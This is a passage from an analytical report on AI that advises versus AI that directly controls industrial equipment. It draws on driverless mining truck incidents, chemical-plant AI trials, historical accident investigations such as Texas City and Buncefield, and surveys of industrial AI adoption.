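Experion Cognition makes both recommendations and automatic decisions. To judge how far the Ruwais trial went from advice toward control, one would have to know which problems the software handled without approval and how often operators stepped in. ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais* gives a related result that concerns only forecasting: in pilots, Honeywell's Operations Assistant predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average.

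Honeywell expects the product to let each operator be responsible for more of the plant, and to help less experienced operators run it as well as veterans. Both may be true while the software works, but the operator who takes over when it fails would then have more equipment to look after and less experience, the combination Bainbridge warned about. The company has been more cautious in buildings, where the risks are lower. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, cites the firm's technology chief as saying that people will run its new building-control AI for now.

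### Driverless trucks in open mines

Mining has the longest public record of failures in directly controlled equipment. The first commercial driverless haul trucks began operating in Chile and Australia in 2008. By 2022 there were 1,070 worldwide, 706 of them in Australia, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report funded by the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH.

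The trucks follow lanes on a digital map. A controller, who may be hundreds of kilometres away, supervises them and plans their work. Water carts, graders and other vehicles with drivers share the roads and carry screens that show where each truck is about to go. A truck brakes if it detects an obstacle.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with driverless trucks in the Western Australian regulator's public summaries for January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of them, the most common type, a vehicle with a driver entered a truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In ten other incidents, trucks lost their grip on wet roads.

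One of the collisions, in 2014, slightly injured a driver. A controller had directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The loop was on the digital map, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground. The truck turned as instructed while a water cart was coming the other way. The cart's driver did not know the truck was about to turn, although the cart had a screen meant to show this. The truck was doing about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* lists inadequate procedures for changing roads in the control system among the causes.

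A near miss in December 2019 is a clear case of mode confusion. A communications trailer failed, and two trucks stopped because the system was keeping them away from nearby vehicles that had lost contact with the network. Staff assumed that the two trucks had lost contact themselves. Two workers went to drive the trucks out by hand while colleagues switched off the other vehicles. When the last of those was off, the system stopped holding the trucks, and both sounded their horns and drove forward as the workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

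The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which they can restart by themselves, rather than "suspended", the safe mode for boarding. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the workers did not notice them. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* also notes that staff could override functions meant as critical safety controls, and that earlier communication faults may have made them less wary.

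Whether driverless trucks are safer overall depends on incident rates, and the published comparisons vary widely.

| Comparison | Baseline | With driverless trucks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto: collision near misses per million truck hours, manual and driverless sites | 2.76 | 0.27 | 90% lower |
| BHP: collision incidents at its Jimblebar mine and at its non-autonomous mines | not given | not given | 75% lower |
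| Jimblebar: all truck incidents per million hours, financial years 2014 and 2018 | 590 | 51 | 91% lower |
| One Western Australian mine: incidents per million hours driven, average for 2014 to 2018 | 968 | 866 | 11% lower |

The first three rows come from Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who obtained the Rio Tinto and BHP comparisons from the companies. Rio Tinto's driverless sites are mostly in Australia, so the difference could partly reflect Australian roads, rules or training. The third row compares one mine with itself over time, so it also reflects the effects of anything else that changed there.

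*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), the source of the last row, argues that driverless trucks changed the mine's risks but did not remove them. Its figures are hard to reconcile with the row above, which also rests on work by Pascoe and appears to describe the same mine. The row above shows the rate falling from 590 to 51, but in the last row manual and driverless trucks both averaged more than 860 over the same years. The two analyses may count incidents or hours differently. Until someone explains the gap, the safest conclusion is that driverless trucks have fewer collisions, but the size of the reduction in incidents of all kinds is unclear.

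Incident counts also leave out the main benefit of driverless trucks, which is that they have no driver to injure. When lightning struck one in 2018 and a tyre exploded, nobody was in the cab. When two driverless trucks collide, the damage is expensive but people are usually unharmed.

Driverless trucks change the risks on wet roads because they cannot detect that a road is wet. Someone has to notice and enter a lower speed limit for that stretch, where a driver would have slowed down and warned colleagues over the radio. In 2019, two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar. According to the trade site Mining Technology, the regulator said BHP had not limited their speed, and it issued the mine an improvement notice.

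Other incidents began with data-entry errors. In one, someone entered the wrong boundary for a driverless drill, and it drove past a line of cones that a driver could have seen, into an area where people were working. Workers called the control room, and the drill stopped about 15 metres from another machine with an operator on board.

Watching several machines is also difficult. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in 2019, a trainee was supervising three bulldozers that could work by themselves. While the trainee was troubleshooting one, another reversed into an excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds because it had not reached its programmed position. The excavator's operator was unhurt. The trainee's workstation showed camera views of the second bulldozer only in a small side panel. The trainee was officially the human on the loop but had no realistic chance of preventing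 the collision.

Truck controllers may have even more to watch. One told researchers that a controller looks after 25 trucks on average and called the work "relentless". The controller contrasted this with the past, when 40 drivers could think for themselves. Several controllers had expected automation to make their job easier but found it harder. Some of the drivers' small decisions, such as slowing down for a puddle, had moved to the control room, where one person had to make them for a whole fleet.

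New accidents continue to cause disputes. In August 2025, the union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile said one driverless truck had hit a shovel and another had overturned the week before (Reuters, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, 2025). The union, which has often criticized BHP, did not report any injuries. In a longer version of the story by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, BHP replied that one accident had happened in March and that the collision with the shovel had put nobody at risk. BHP had finished introducing 33 driverless trucks at one part of the mine a month before the union's statement.

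### When operators switch the controller off

Operators who distrust an automatic controller can usually turn it off. During the 35-day trial at ENEOS, a staff member received several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had never thought of. According to Yokogawa, the operators later became comfortable with it.

The 35 days without a manual takeover are good evidence that the AI could run the tower, since product quality held and nothing forced the operators to step in. They are weaker evidence that the operators trusted the AI because, judging by these calls, they felt they needed permission to stop it. A plant where an uneasy operator has to phone someone first will report fewer takeovers than one where the operator can take over immediately. Asking first may be reasonable in a short, closely watched trial, but in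 routine operation it could delay a necessary intervention.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe an underground mine where an operator stays beside the machine and takes over in difficult ground, because automatic drills cannot cope with all types of rock. The operators said they had lost some of their manual drilling skill, but the drilling left to them is the hardest kind.

Switching the AI off can also distort the savings a company reports. Suppose an AI saves 14 per cent on mild days and 4 per cent on hot ones, and the building uses the same amount of energy on each. If the AI always runs, it saves 9 per cent. If operators switch it off on hot days for fear of losing cooling, it saves only 7 per cent overall, but a supplier could truthfully advertise the 14 per cent it saves while on. Luo and colleagues avoided this by fixing the alternating days in advance, so nobody could choose to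 run the AI only on easy days.

An operator can also leave a controller on but narrow its limits until it can do almost nothing. If the tank's AI may choose any set point between 50 and 75, narrowing the range to between 59 and 61 stops it from preparing for a batch, although the plant's records will still show it running all day. Companies should therefore record the limits as well as the hours of use.

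### What people still do

When AI controls equipment directly, people no longer approve each action, but they still have a good deal of other work. The table compares four of the cases and leaves out Borouge's, which is still too early to include.

| Task | Google cooling | Two buildings | ENEOS tower | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Operators define safety limits | Facility managers and Trane agree on 83 limits | Engineers write rules for the valves | Staff map lanes and set speed zones |
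| Watch | Operators supervise | Researchers check for broken limits | Operators watch the DCS and its alarms | One controller supervises about 25 trucks |
| Stop | Operators leave AI mode at any time | The building's controls can switch back to their usual rules | Operators turn the AI off | Field staff call the control room |
| Recover | Automatic rules take over | Automatic rules take over | Operators go back to conventional control | Workers board a stopped truck and drive it |
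| Maintain | Engineers widen the limits as the AI matures | Engineers clean data and technicians recalibrate sensors | Engineers refine the model | Staff look after roads, networks and software |

The systems differ most in how they recover. In the cooling systems, an older automatic controller takes over, so nobody has to act quickly or remember a rarely used skill. At ENEOS, recovery depends on people who can still work the valves. In the mines, people have to approach the machines that automation was meant to keep them away from, which is why the two workers were standing next to trucks that started to move.

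Stopping also has different consequences, because the tower returns to the control it had before the AI, while a truck that stops on a ramp becomes an obstacle for the trucks behind it. In 2018, a worker restarted a stopped truck by hand and drove it into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck was not yet fully broadcasting its position, and the driver had no indication of this. Haight and Burgess-Limerick use this collision to argue that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed.

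Maintenance is easy to overlook because it happens between failures. Mines have to test each software update themselves, partly because manufacturers give them limited information about what has changed. One software error let a controller bypass an interlock and tip a load into a closed crusher. An interlock that depends on the same software as the controller gives much less protection than the separate interlock on the tank.

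### Projects that nobody announces

Companies have more reason to publicise a controller that works than one they abandoned. Suppose 20 plants try an AI like the one at ENEOS, four cut their steam use by 40 per cent, and the other 16 give up. The average saving across all 20 is 8 per cent, but a reader of press releases would see only the four successes. The real success rate could be higher or lower than in this invented example, and readers cannot work it out from the published cases.

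Haight and Burgess-Limerick found some of the failures in mining because they visited sites instead of relying only on announcements. One underground mine gave up on automatic loaders before finishing the project. Human drivers sometimes scraped the walls to get around the tight turns in its tunnels, but the automatic loaders kept a safe distance and stopped. Other mines also abandoned the technology, and the Northparkes mine in Australia succeeded only on its third attempt.

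Northparkes' eventual success depended heavily on its operators. They found that four loaders were too tiring for one person to supervise and settled on three. After frequent unimportant messages led an operator to miss a critical one, they also had engineers remove fault alarms that were useful only during installation. Someone who studied only the first two attempts might have concluded that automatic loading did not work there.

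Even among published projects, relatively few report results from real equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms, and that researchers seldom connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves. Such studies can report a better forecast without anyone having changed a set point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the case for learned control in commercial buildings rests on two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread rollout.

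A long run without trouble also shows less about rare failures than it seems to. ENEOS reports more than four years without problems related to the model. If serious problems occur at random at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4λ). When λ is 0.75, or one problem every 16 months on average, the chance is 5 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the record rules out only higher rates. To show with the same confidence that the AI fails dangerously no more than once in about 11 years, the lowest rate HSE lets a plant claim for an ordinary control system, ENEOS would need about 34 years without such a failure. Twelve similar towers could provide the same evidence in under three years if their owners also reported any failures.

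## Accident investigations: what failed when people and instruments disagreed

Much of what engineers know about rare failures comes from official accident investigations. The five accidents in this section happened between 1979 and 2005, and none involved AI. They are still relevant to the choice between AI that advises and AI that acts, because both depend on the same kinds of sensors, displays and alarms that misled these operators. The investigators did not consider AI, so any conclusion about what an AI would have known or done is an inference from their findings.

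### Valves that were not where the panel showed them

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let off steam. The reactor shut down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

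The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light on the control panel had misled the operators. The light showed only that the control system had signaled a valve to close, not that the valve had closed. The operators also judged the amount of water in the reactor by the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that keeps the pressure steady.

| Time since the first pump stopped | In the plant | In the control room |
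|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve sticks open | The light indicates that it has closed |
| 2 minutes | Pressure drops, and emergency pumps start injecting 1,000 gallons a minute | The pressurizer level is rising |
| About 4½ minutes | Injection falls below 100 gallons a minute | Operators have cut it back, thinking there is too much water |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor begins to boil, and the steam pushes water into the pressurizer | The level rises further |
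| About 10 minutes | Leaked water collects in a sump in the reactor building | An alarm reports high water in the sump |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | Operators have closed a backup valve |

Other readings pointed to the leak. The pipe leading away from the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to readings of about 198°F. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that listed them ran more than an hour and a half behind.

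An advisory AI that took the valve's status from the panel signal would have started with the same false information as the operators. To correct the error, it would have had to trust the falling pressure, the hot pipe and the water in the sump more than the signal. A program with a good physical model of the reactor might have done that within minutes. A program trained on the plant's own records would have had more trouble, because they probably contained no similar case. A manager called in that morning had never seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was low. Training in a simulator might not have helped either. According to the Commission's full report, nobody had programmed the reactor supplier's training simulator to reproduce these conditions.

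If an AI had controlled the plant directly, the result would have depended on its goal. A controller set to hold the pressurizer level steady would have cut the injection, as the operators did. The emergency pumps simply started when the pressure fell, and the Commission concluded that they would have prevented the core damage if the operators had left them alone. This is good evidence for letting a simple protection system act without approval, but not for letting a learned controller do so.

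A sensor on the valve itself could have stopped the sequence of events in the first minute. So could an interlock that kept people from cutting the injection while the pressure was low. The interlock would have risked filling the cooling system completely, which the operators had learned never to allow because it makes pressure hard to control and can damage equipment. But that damage would have been far less serious than an uncovered core.

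On 24 July 1994, a control valve at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, according to HSE's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The screens gave no overview of the process, and so many alarms went off that operators could not respond to them effectively. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

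A program could have caught this fault by comparing the valve's indicated position with the flow beyond it, if a meter measured that flow, because a shut valve lets nothing through. The warning would have had to arrive before the alarm flood. In the formaldehyde simulator, several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and at Milford Haven another message would have competed with the alarms. An AI in direct control that relied on the valve's indicated position would have had no reason to stop the feed. An interlock on the level in the vessel before the valve could have stopped the feed, but it would also have taken the decision to keep running away from the operators.

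### A tower that filled while its level reading fell

HSE recommended in 1997 that control screens show an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a material balance, which compares what goes into a unit with what comes out. In 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had neither. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes what followed in its 2007 report.

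The refinery was restarting a 170-foot tower that separates a mixture of hydrocarbons into a light and a heavy product. The tower's level instrument measured only a five-foot span near the bottom. On the night of 22 to 23 March 2005, a crew filled the tower until the instrument read 99 per cent. The instrument's alarm went off at 3:09. A second alarm with a separate switch should also have sounded, but it had failed and nobody noticed.

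The day operator took over with a one-line log entry to go by. He believed he had instructions not to send the heavy product to storage, so he closed the outlet valve at the bottom of the tower. He restarted the feed at 9:51.

| Time | Level on the screen | Level in the tower, as later calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 99% | 13 feet |
| 11:16 | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
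| 12:42 | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The reading fell because liquid had completely covered the instrument, so its output varied with the liquid's density, which dropped as a furnace heated the tower. The Oil & Gas Journal article *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that technicians had also calibrated the instrument from data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975. The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, and when the second alarm did not sound, he took that as confirmation that it had.

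At about 13:14 the tower overflowed. Liquid passed through relief valves into a drum with an open stack, shot out of the top and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The screens held enough information to show that the falling level reading could not be right. At 10:10 one screen showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower, and another showed 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was also wrong, because almost nothing was leaving, but even these two figures give a net gain of 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 an hour. At that rate the tower would have gained nearly 1,900 barrels by 12:59, when liquid began to flow out.

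This is the strongest case among the five for an advisory system, though the system would not need AI, since a program could do the subtraction every minute. It was hard for the operator to do it himself. BP estimated that running his three units in steady conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, which left seven and a half minutes an hour for the startup. He had also worked 29 days in a row.

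An AI that learned from the plant's history could have done worse than the subtraction. The CSB studied computer records of 19 startups over five years, including this one. In 15 of them, operators had filled the tower beyond the instrument's range, and in most they had run it in ways the written procedure did not allow. A program trained to flag anything unusual would probably have learned that a tower filled out of range was normal. It would also have had trouble spotting the failed alarm, because the reading at which the alarm should have sounded was missing from the control system's data and the training materials. The investigators had to calculate it, and got about 78 per cent.

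An automatic controller operating the valve directly would have made the right move even with a badly wrong level reading. The procedure called for an ordinary automatic loop to hold the level at 50 per cent by adjusting the outlet valve. The reading never fell below 78 per cent while the tower was filling that morning, so the loop would have opened the valve. But operators often ran the valve by hand during startups because the level swung so much that they feared losing the flow to the furnace, which could damage the furnace. They might well have switched an AI off for the same reason. An AI left on would have sent the product to a storage tank that the tank crew had logged as filling up, so it would have needed that tank's level too.

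At 12:42 the operator began opening the outlet valve, and by 13:02 as much liquid was leaving the tower as entering it. But the hot outgoing liquid warmed the incoming feed, which made the contents of the tower expand, so the level kept rising even as the total amount of liquid fell. An AI that first recognised the problem at 12:42 and opened the outlet would have done what the operator did. Stopping the feed at 10:30 could have prevented the overflow, whether an AI did it directly or advised the operator to do it.

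A separate level switch that automatically shut off the feed could have prevented the overflow, but only if it was set at the right height. A switch set at 78 per cent would have stopped most of the earlier startups, and people would have looked for ways round it. Setting it at 30 feet would have allowed the crew's usual practice. If the level rose steadily between the calculated values, the liquid reached 30 feet at about 10:20, almost three hours before the overflow.

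### A gauge that stuck about once a week

The invented tank's stuck sensor closely resembles a real failure at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators responsible for major hazards, describes a petrol delivery into Tank 912 that began at 18:50 on 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning, the level on the screen stopped rising, although petrol was still flowing in. The tank's three high-level alarms all used the stuck gauge, so none sounded.

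An independent switch should have closed the pipeline valves when the petrol reached a higher level. A padlock was supposed to hold the switch's test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to deter tampering and did not fit it, which left the switch inoperable. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed the vapour, and at 06:01 someone on the site pressed the fire alarm. The alarm started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion, which injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

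An AI in direct control that relied on the gauge would have kept filling the tank. An advisory AI would have found nothing wrong with the level itself, but might have noticed that the reading had suddenly gone flat after climbing for hours. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because a tank can fill from a pipeline while road tankers draw petrol from it. At a flow of 550 cubic metres an hour, about 1,400 cubic metres entered the tank after the gauge stuck. The supervisors could not calculate this because they had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline, and they did not know that it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. An AI connected only to the depot's own computers would not have had the flow data either.

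Software simpler than an AI could have helped, but someone had to set it up, as they would have had to with an AI. The gauging system let operators enter an intended movement, such as filling, and could sound an alarm if the level did not change as expected. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reports that this function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night and that operators had not been using it properly.

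Even a correct diagnosis might not have stopped the flow quickly. The supervisors' screen had a red emergency stop button meant to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Apart from the failed switch, they could stop the pipeline only by telephoning another terminal or using a call point on the neighbouring site. The button would not have worked for a person watching an automatic system or for an AI sending commands through it.

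The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. The independent switches were unreliable too, and the regulators found that each device's weakness left the Buncefield site more dependent on the other. A nearby tank had operated for at least nine months without a working switch. If such a switch were out of service for nine months in ten years and otherwise never failed, it would be unavailable 7.5 per cent of the time, or about one time in 13. The earlier estimate for the invented tank assumed one time in 100, and a control failure every 11 years. With one in 13 for the switch, a stuck sensor that also silences the alarm would lead to an overflow about once in 150 years instead of once in 1,100.

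### An alarm screen that went quiet

Buncefield's supervisors relied on alarms to know when to act, and the day operator at Texas City took the absence of an alarm as a sign that all was well. The same reliance on alarms contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

Early in the afternoon of August 14, 2003, the alarm function in the control-room software of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, failed without warning the operators (The Register, 2004). The software was meant to alert them to network events with visible and audible signals, according to IT World Canada. Three high-voltage lines then touched trees and went out of service. The operators did not know this and took no action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's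 *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) listed the silent failure of the alarm among the direct causes.

An AI that relied on the alarm list would have found no sign of a problem, but one that read measurements directly from the lines could have detected within seconds that three were carrying no power, provided the measurements were still arriving. An engineer adding AI to a plant's existing software has to choose between these two sources, and the alarm list is likely to be easier to connect because it already condenses thousands of readings into a short summary.

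Even with a correct warning, operators would have faced a hard decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. An advisory AI would have had to persuade operators to cut off customers while their alarm screen showed nothing wrong, and they would probably have wanted to phone someone before acting.

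An AI in direct control could have disconnected the area at once, but it could also have done so because of a false reading. Suppose that disconnecting the area cuts off one million people and prevents a blackout for 50 million (the first figure is invented). If only the number of people affected matters, disconnecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a blackout is above one in 50. But if a company disconnected the area each time the chance was right at that threshold, about 49 of every 50 disconnections would be unnecessary, and each would cut off a million people. Few managers would accept that from software or from an operator, even though the rule minimizes the expected number of people who lose power.

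A simpler remedy for the silent failure itself would have been a separate device that sent a test alarm through the software every minute and sounded a buzzer if the alarm did not appear on the screen. The device would not have needed any information about the power lines. Operators would have learned from the buzzer only that they could no longer rely on the absence of alarms, but they needed to know that first.

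### What accident reports leave out

In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same type of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier. The operators there also wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. There were no serious consequences, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The supplier and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. Few people outside the industry would have heard of Davis-Besse if a presidential commission had not looked for precedents after Three Mile Island.

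Disaster investigations give a poor estimate of how often people cope when instruments fail. At Buncefield, supervisors sometimes freed the stuck gauge themselves by raising it and letting it settle, and at other times called in the contractor. If people successfully handled all 14 earlier failures, their success rate was 14 out of 15, or 93 per cent. Counting only the night of the explosion would make it zero. It is uncertain how much their actions mattered, because the tank may have been far from full during many of the earlier failures. The site's defects log can't be used to find out, since none of the 14 were recorded there. Mine regulators, by contrast, have published near misses with driverless trucks as well as injuries, which makes their record more useful for judging how people and machines cope.

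Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. At Texas City, the level rose beyond the instrument's range before the explosion, but it had also done so in 14 of the 18 earlier startups, none of which ended in an explosion. An operator who treated it as a sign of imminent disaster would have been wrong 14 times out of 15. The tower really was too full each time, so managers had good reason to change the equipment or the procedure, but the out-of-range level did little to help the operator tell that morning's startup from the earlier ones.

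The same problem affects inferences about AI. It is easy to imagine a program that rejects the level instrument's readings once we know they were wrong. A fairer test would run the program on the records of all 19 startups, without any indication of which one ended badly, and count how often it would have stopped the unit. If it stopped all 19, it would have prevented the explosion, but the refinery would soon have switched it off. Stopping only the last startup would be impressive, though a single success could still be luck.

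Accident reports are also a weak basis for comparing the number of human and machine errors, because investigators choose how far back to trace the causes. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, refused to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It traced the causes to decisions by people and organisations, whereas the joint task force counted the alarm failure itself as a cause. After the Texas City explosion, BP emphasised that following the procedures would have prevented it. The CSB accepted that the operators had made errors but put more weight on the broken instruments, poor screens, thin staffing and outdated procedures that BP's managers had tolerated. Investigators could therefore classify the same accident as human error, equipment failure or bad management. This makes the claim that a large share of accidents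 comes from human error weak support for automating the human's job, particularly since people would also set up and maintain the automation.

Even a detailed investigation may record a successful human action poorly. The commission that investigated Three Mile Island knew to the second when the first pump stopped, and knew that operators ended the leak at 6:22 by closing the backup valve. But it could not establish whose idea that was. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and also that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do.

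## Surveys: how common each role is and what workers report

Surveys cover more typical sites than company announcements or accident reports do, because companies choose which AI projects to announce and accident investigators study sites where something went wrong. But few surveys record whether an AI's output goes to a person or to the equipment. The closest survey is about particle accelerators and covers all automation, with or without AI.

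### Accelerators now and in 2035

In September 2025, people who run accelerators met for a workshop in Saskatoon, Canada. For *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community*, Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues (2026) asked them to rate their own machines on a scale adapted from the car industry's levels of self-driving.

| Level | What runs by itself | What operators do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Set currents and voltages directly |
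| 1 | Monitoring and software interlocks | Tune the machine through physics parameters instead of raw hardware settings |
| 2 | Routine sequences, and tuning routines once started | Start the routines |
| 3 | Feedback loops that hold performance steady | Step in when goals or conditions change |
| 4 | All major procedures, including setup and fine-tuning | Start and supervise them |
| 5 | Everything except physical repairs | Nothing in routine operation |

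Software first controls the tuning directly at Level 2, where an operator starts a routine that changes several settings without separate approval for each one. The scale has no separate level for software that recommends a setting and waits for the operator's response.

Of the 29 complete responses, about a third put their accelerator at Level 1, and most of the rest chose Level 2 or 3. Only the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was at Level 4. Nearly 60 per cent expected to reach at least Level 3 after the upgrades already planned, and almost 60 per cent predicted Level 4 by 2035. About one in ten thought they would still be at Level 1 then, and nobody expected Level 5.

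Reimann and colleagues call these forecasts optimistic. The ratings are also rather subjective. Two machines each had two people rate them for the present, after the upgrades and in 2035, and four of those six pairs of ratings differed by one level. There were so few responses that if three of the machines expected to reach Level 3 really belonged at Level 2, the share reaching at least Level 3 would fall from nearly 60 per cent to about 48.

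AI's part in these plans is small or fairly large, depending on what counts as AI. When asked what would drive the next step, 62 per cent of respondents named automatic tuning, 45 per cent named sequencers (programs that carry out fixed steps in order) and 31 per cent named feedback systems. Fewer named neural networks, and hardly any named language models. But one of the tuning methods is Bayesian optimisation, which many researchers would call machine learning because it builds a statistical model from each trial and uses it to choose the next.

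Fermilab's position is hard to compare with these results, because Miceli and colleagues rated its automation on a different scale.

### What counts as AI in a factory

The best figures for factories come from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which analyses a mandatory 2021 survey of American plants that the researchers helped the US Census Bureau design. About 68 per cent of the plants surveyed responded, typically through their managers, and the main analysis uses roughly 28,500 plants. The researchers weighted the shares below to represent all 300,000 or so manufacturing plants in the country.

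| What the plant used in 2021 | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| At least some information in digital form | 91% |
| Descriptive statistics, including real-time dashboards | 73% |
| Predictive analytics | 65% |
| Any AI, by use or by technology | 22.8% |
| A specific AI technology, such as machine vision or AI-enabled robots | 12.6% |

In a single year, the share of American factories using AI was two-thirds if any statistical forecast counts as AI, but one in eight if only the listed technologies count. Across all plants, including those with no AI, the average share of production that relied on it was only 8 per cent.

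The survey defined AI as a system that learns about its environment and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". That would include a forecast that the tank's level will reach zero at 4:50, a message recommending a set point of 75 and a controller that changes the set point to 75 by itself, so the 22.8 per cent can't be divided into advice and direct control. The narrower list of technologies doesn't separate them either, because it includes both automated vehicles, which act, and speech recognition, which may be used only to take notes. McElheran and colleagues explain that low adoption and the Census Bureau's confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing a finer breakdown.

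They found that dashboards are a poor sign that a plant uses AI. After adjusting for other differences, including use of predictive analytics, plants that relied more on descriptive statistics used slightly less AI. Plants that relied more on predictive analytics used considerably more. Many plants evidently stop at the dashboard, though a company may well add sensors, then a dashboard, then recommendations.

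Managers named cost most often as an obstacle (43 per cent), followed by the lack of a suitable use (28 per cent). Only 1 per cent named uncertainty about regulation. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI.

### A change of wording

More recent official figures cover AI of all kinds, including chatbots. Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau's regular business survey asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking about AI in "any of its business functions". According to Goldschlag, of the research organisation Economic Innovation Group, the share answering yes was 10 per cent in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3 per cent in November under the new one. Under the old wording, the share had risen from 4.6 to 10 per cent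 since the beginning of 2024, so most of the jump by November must come from the change in the question.

The software company Digit's *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* puts the share of manufacturers using AI at 13.9 per cent in February 2026, up from 1.8 per cent in September 2023. The 2026 figure is useful, but comparing it with the 2023 figure isn't, because the wording of the survey question changed between those dates. The new question covers many uses of AI unrelated to running a factory's process, such as writing advertisements.

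Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 per cent of all businesses used AI in early May, compared with 37 per cent of those with at least 250 employees. A large chemical company is therefore more likely to use AI than the average for manufacturers implies, though not necessarily in its control rooms. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that firms with AI used it most for sales and marketing, and that production was among the least common uses. About 117,000 businesses responded, but that was only around 10 per cent of those asked, and firms interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

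Business use of AI in the European Union rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20.0 per cent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu. A list of AI technologies from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, only partly separates AI that advises from AI that acts. In the version reproduced in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, one category combines "automating different workflows or assisting in decision making", and another covers machines that move by making autonomous decisions based on their surroundings. A driverless haul truck clearly belongs in the second category, but the AI that moves two valves at ENEOS probably doesn't.

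Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, a summary of Eurostat data, reports that 26.2 per cent of EU manufacturers with AI used it for production in 2024, slightly fewer than used it for marketing and sales. After interviews with companies and business associations that ended in April 2025, the OECD's *AI in manufacturing* called adoption in the sector "modest and highly fragmented". (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects economic data.)

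AI use appears much higher in surveys of people than in surveys of firms. In the second quarter of 2026, 47.7 per cent of American manufacturing workers used generative AI for work, up from 35.0 per cent a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). The same gap exists across the whole economy. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts use in late 2025 at about 18 per cent of firms and 41 per cent of workers. Both figures can be right, because a large firm counts once in a survey of firms but may employ thousands of the workers covered by a survey of people, and some people use a chatbot that their employer never introduced.

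The workers' figure is still a poor guide to AI use in control rooms. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, found the lowest use in tasks that involve manual work or direct interaction with people or equipment. They suggest that responsibility for safety, or legal liability, may limit use in some of this work. A process engineer who uses a chatbot to write emails also counts as a user, even if no AI has access to the plant.

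### Tasks replaced and tasks supported

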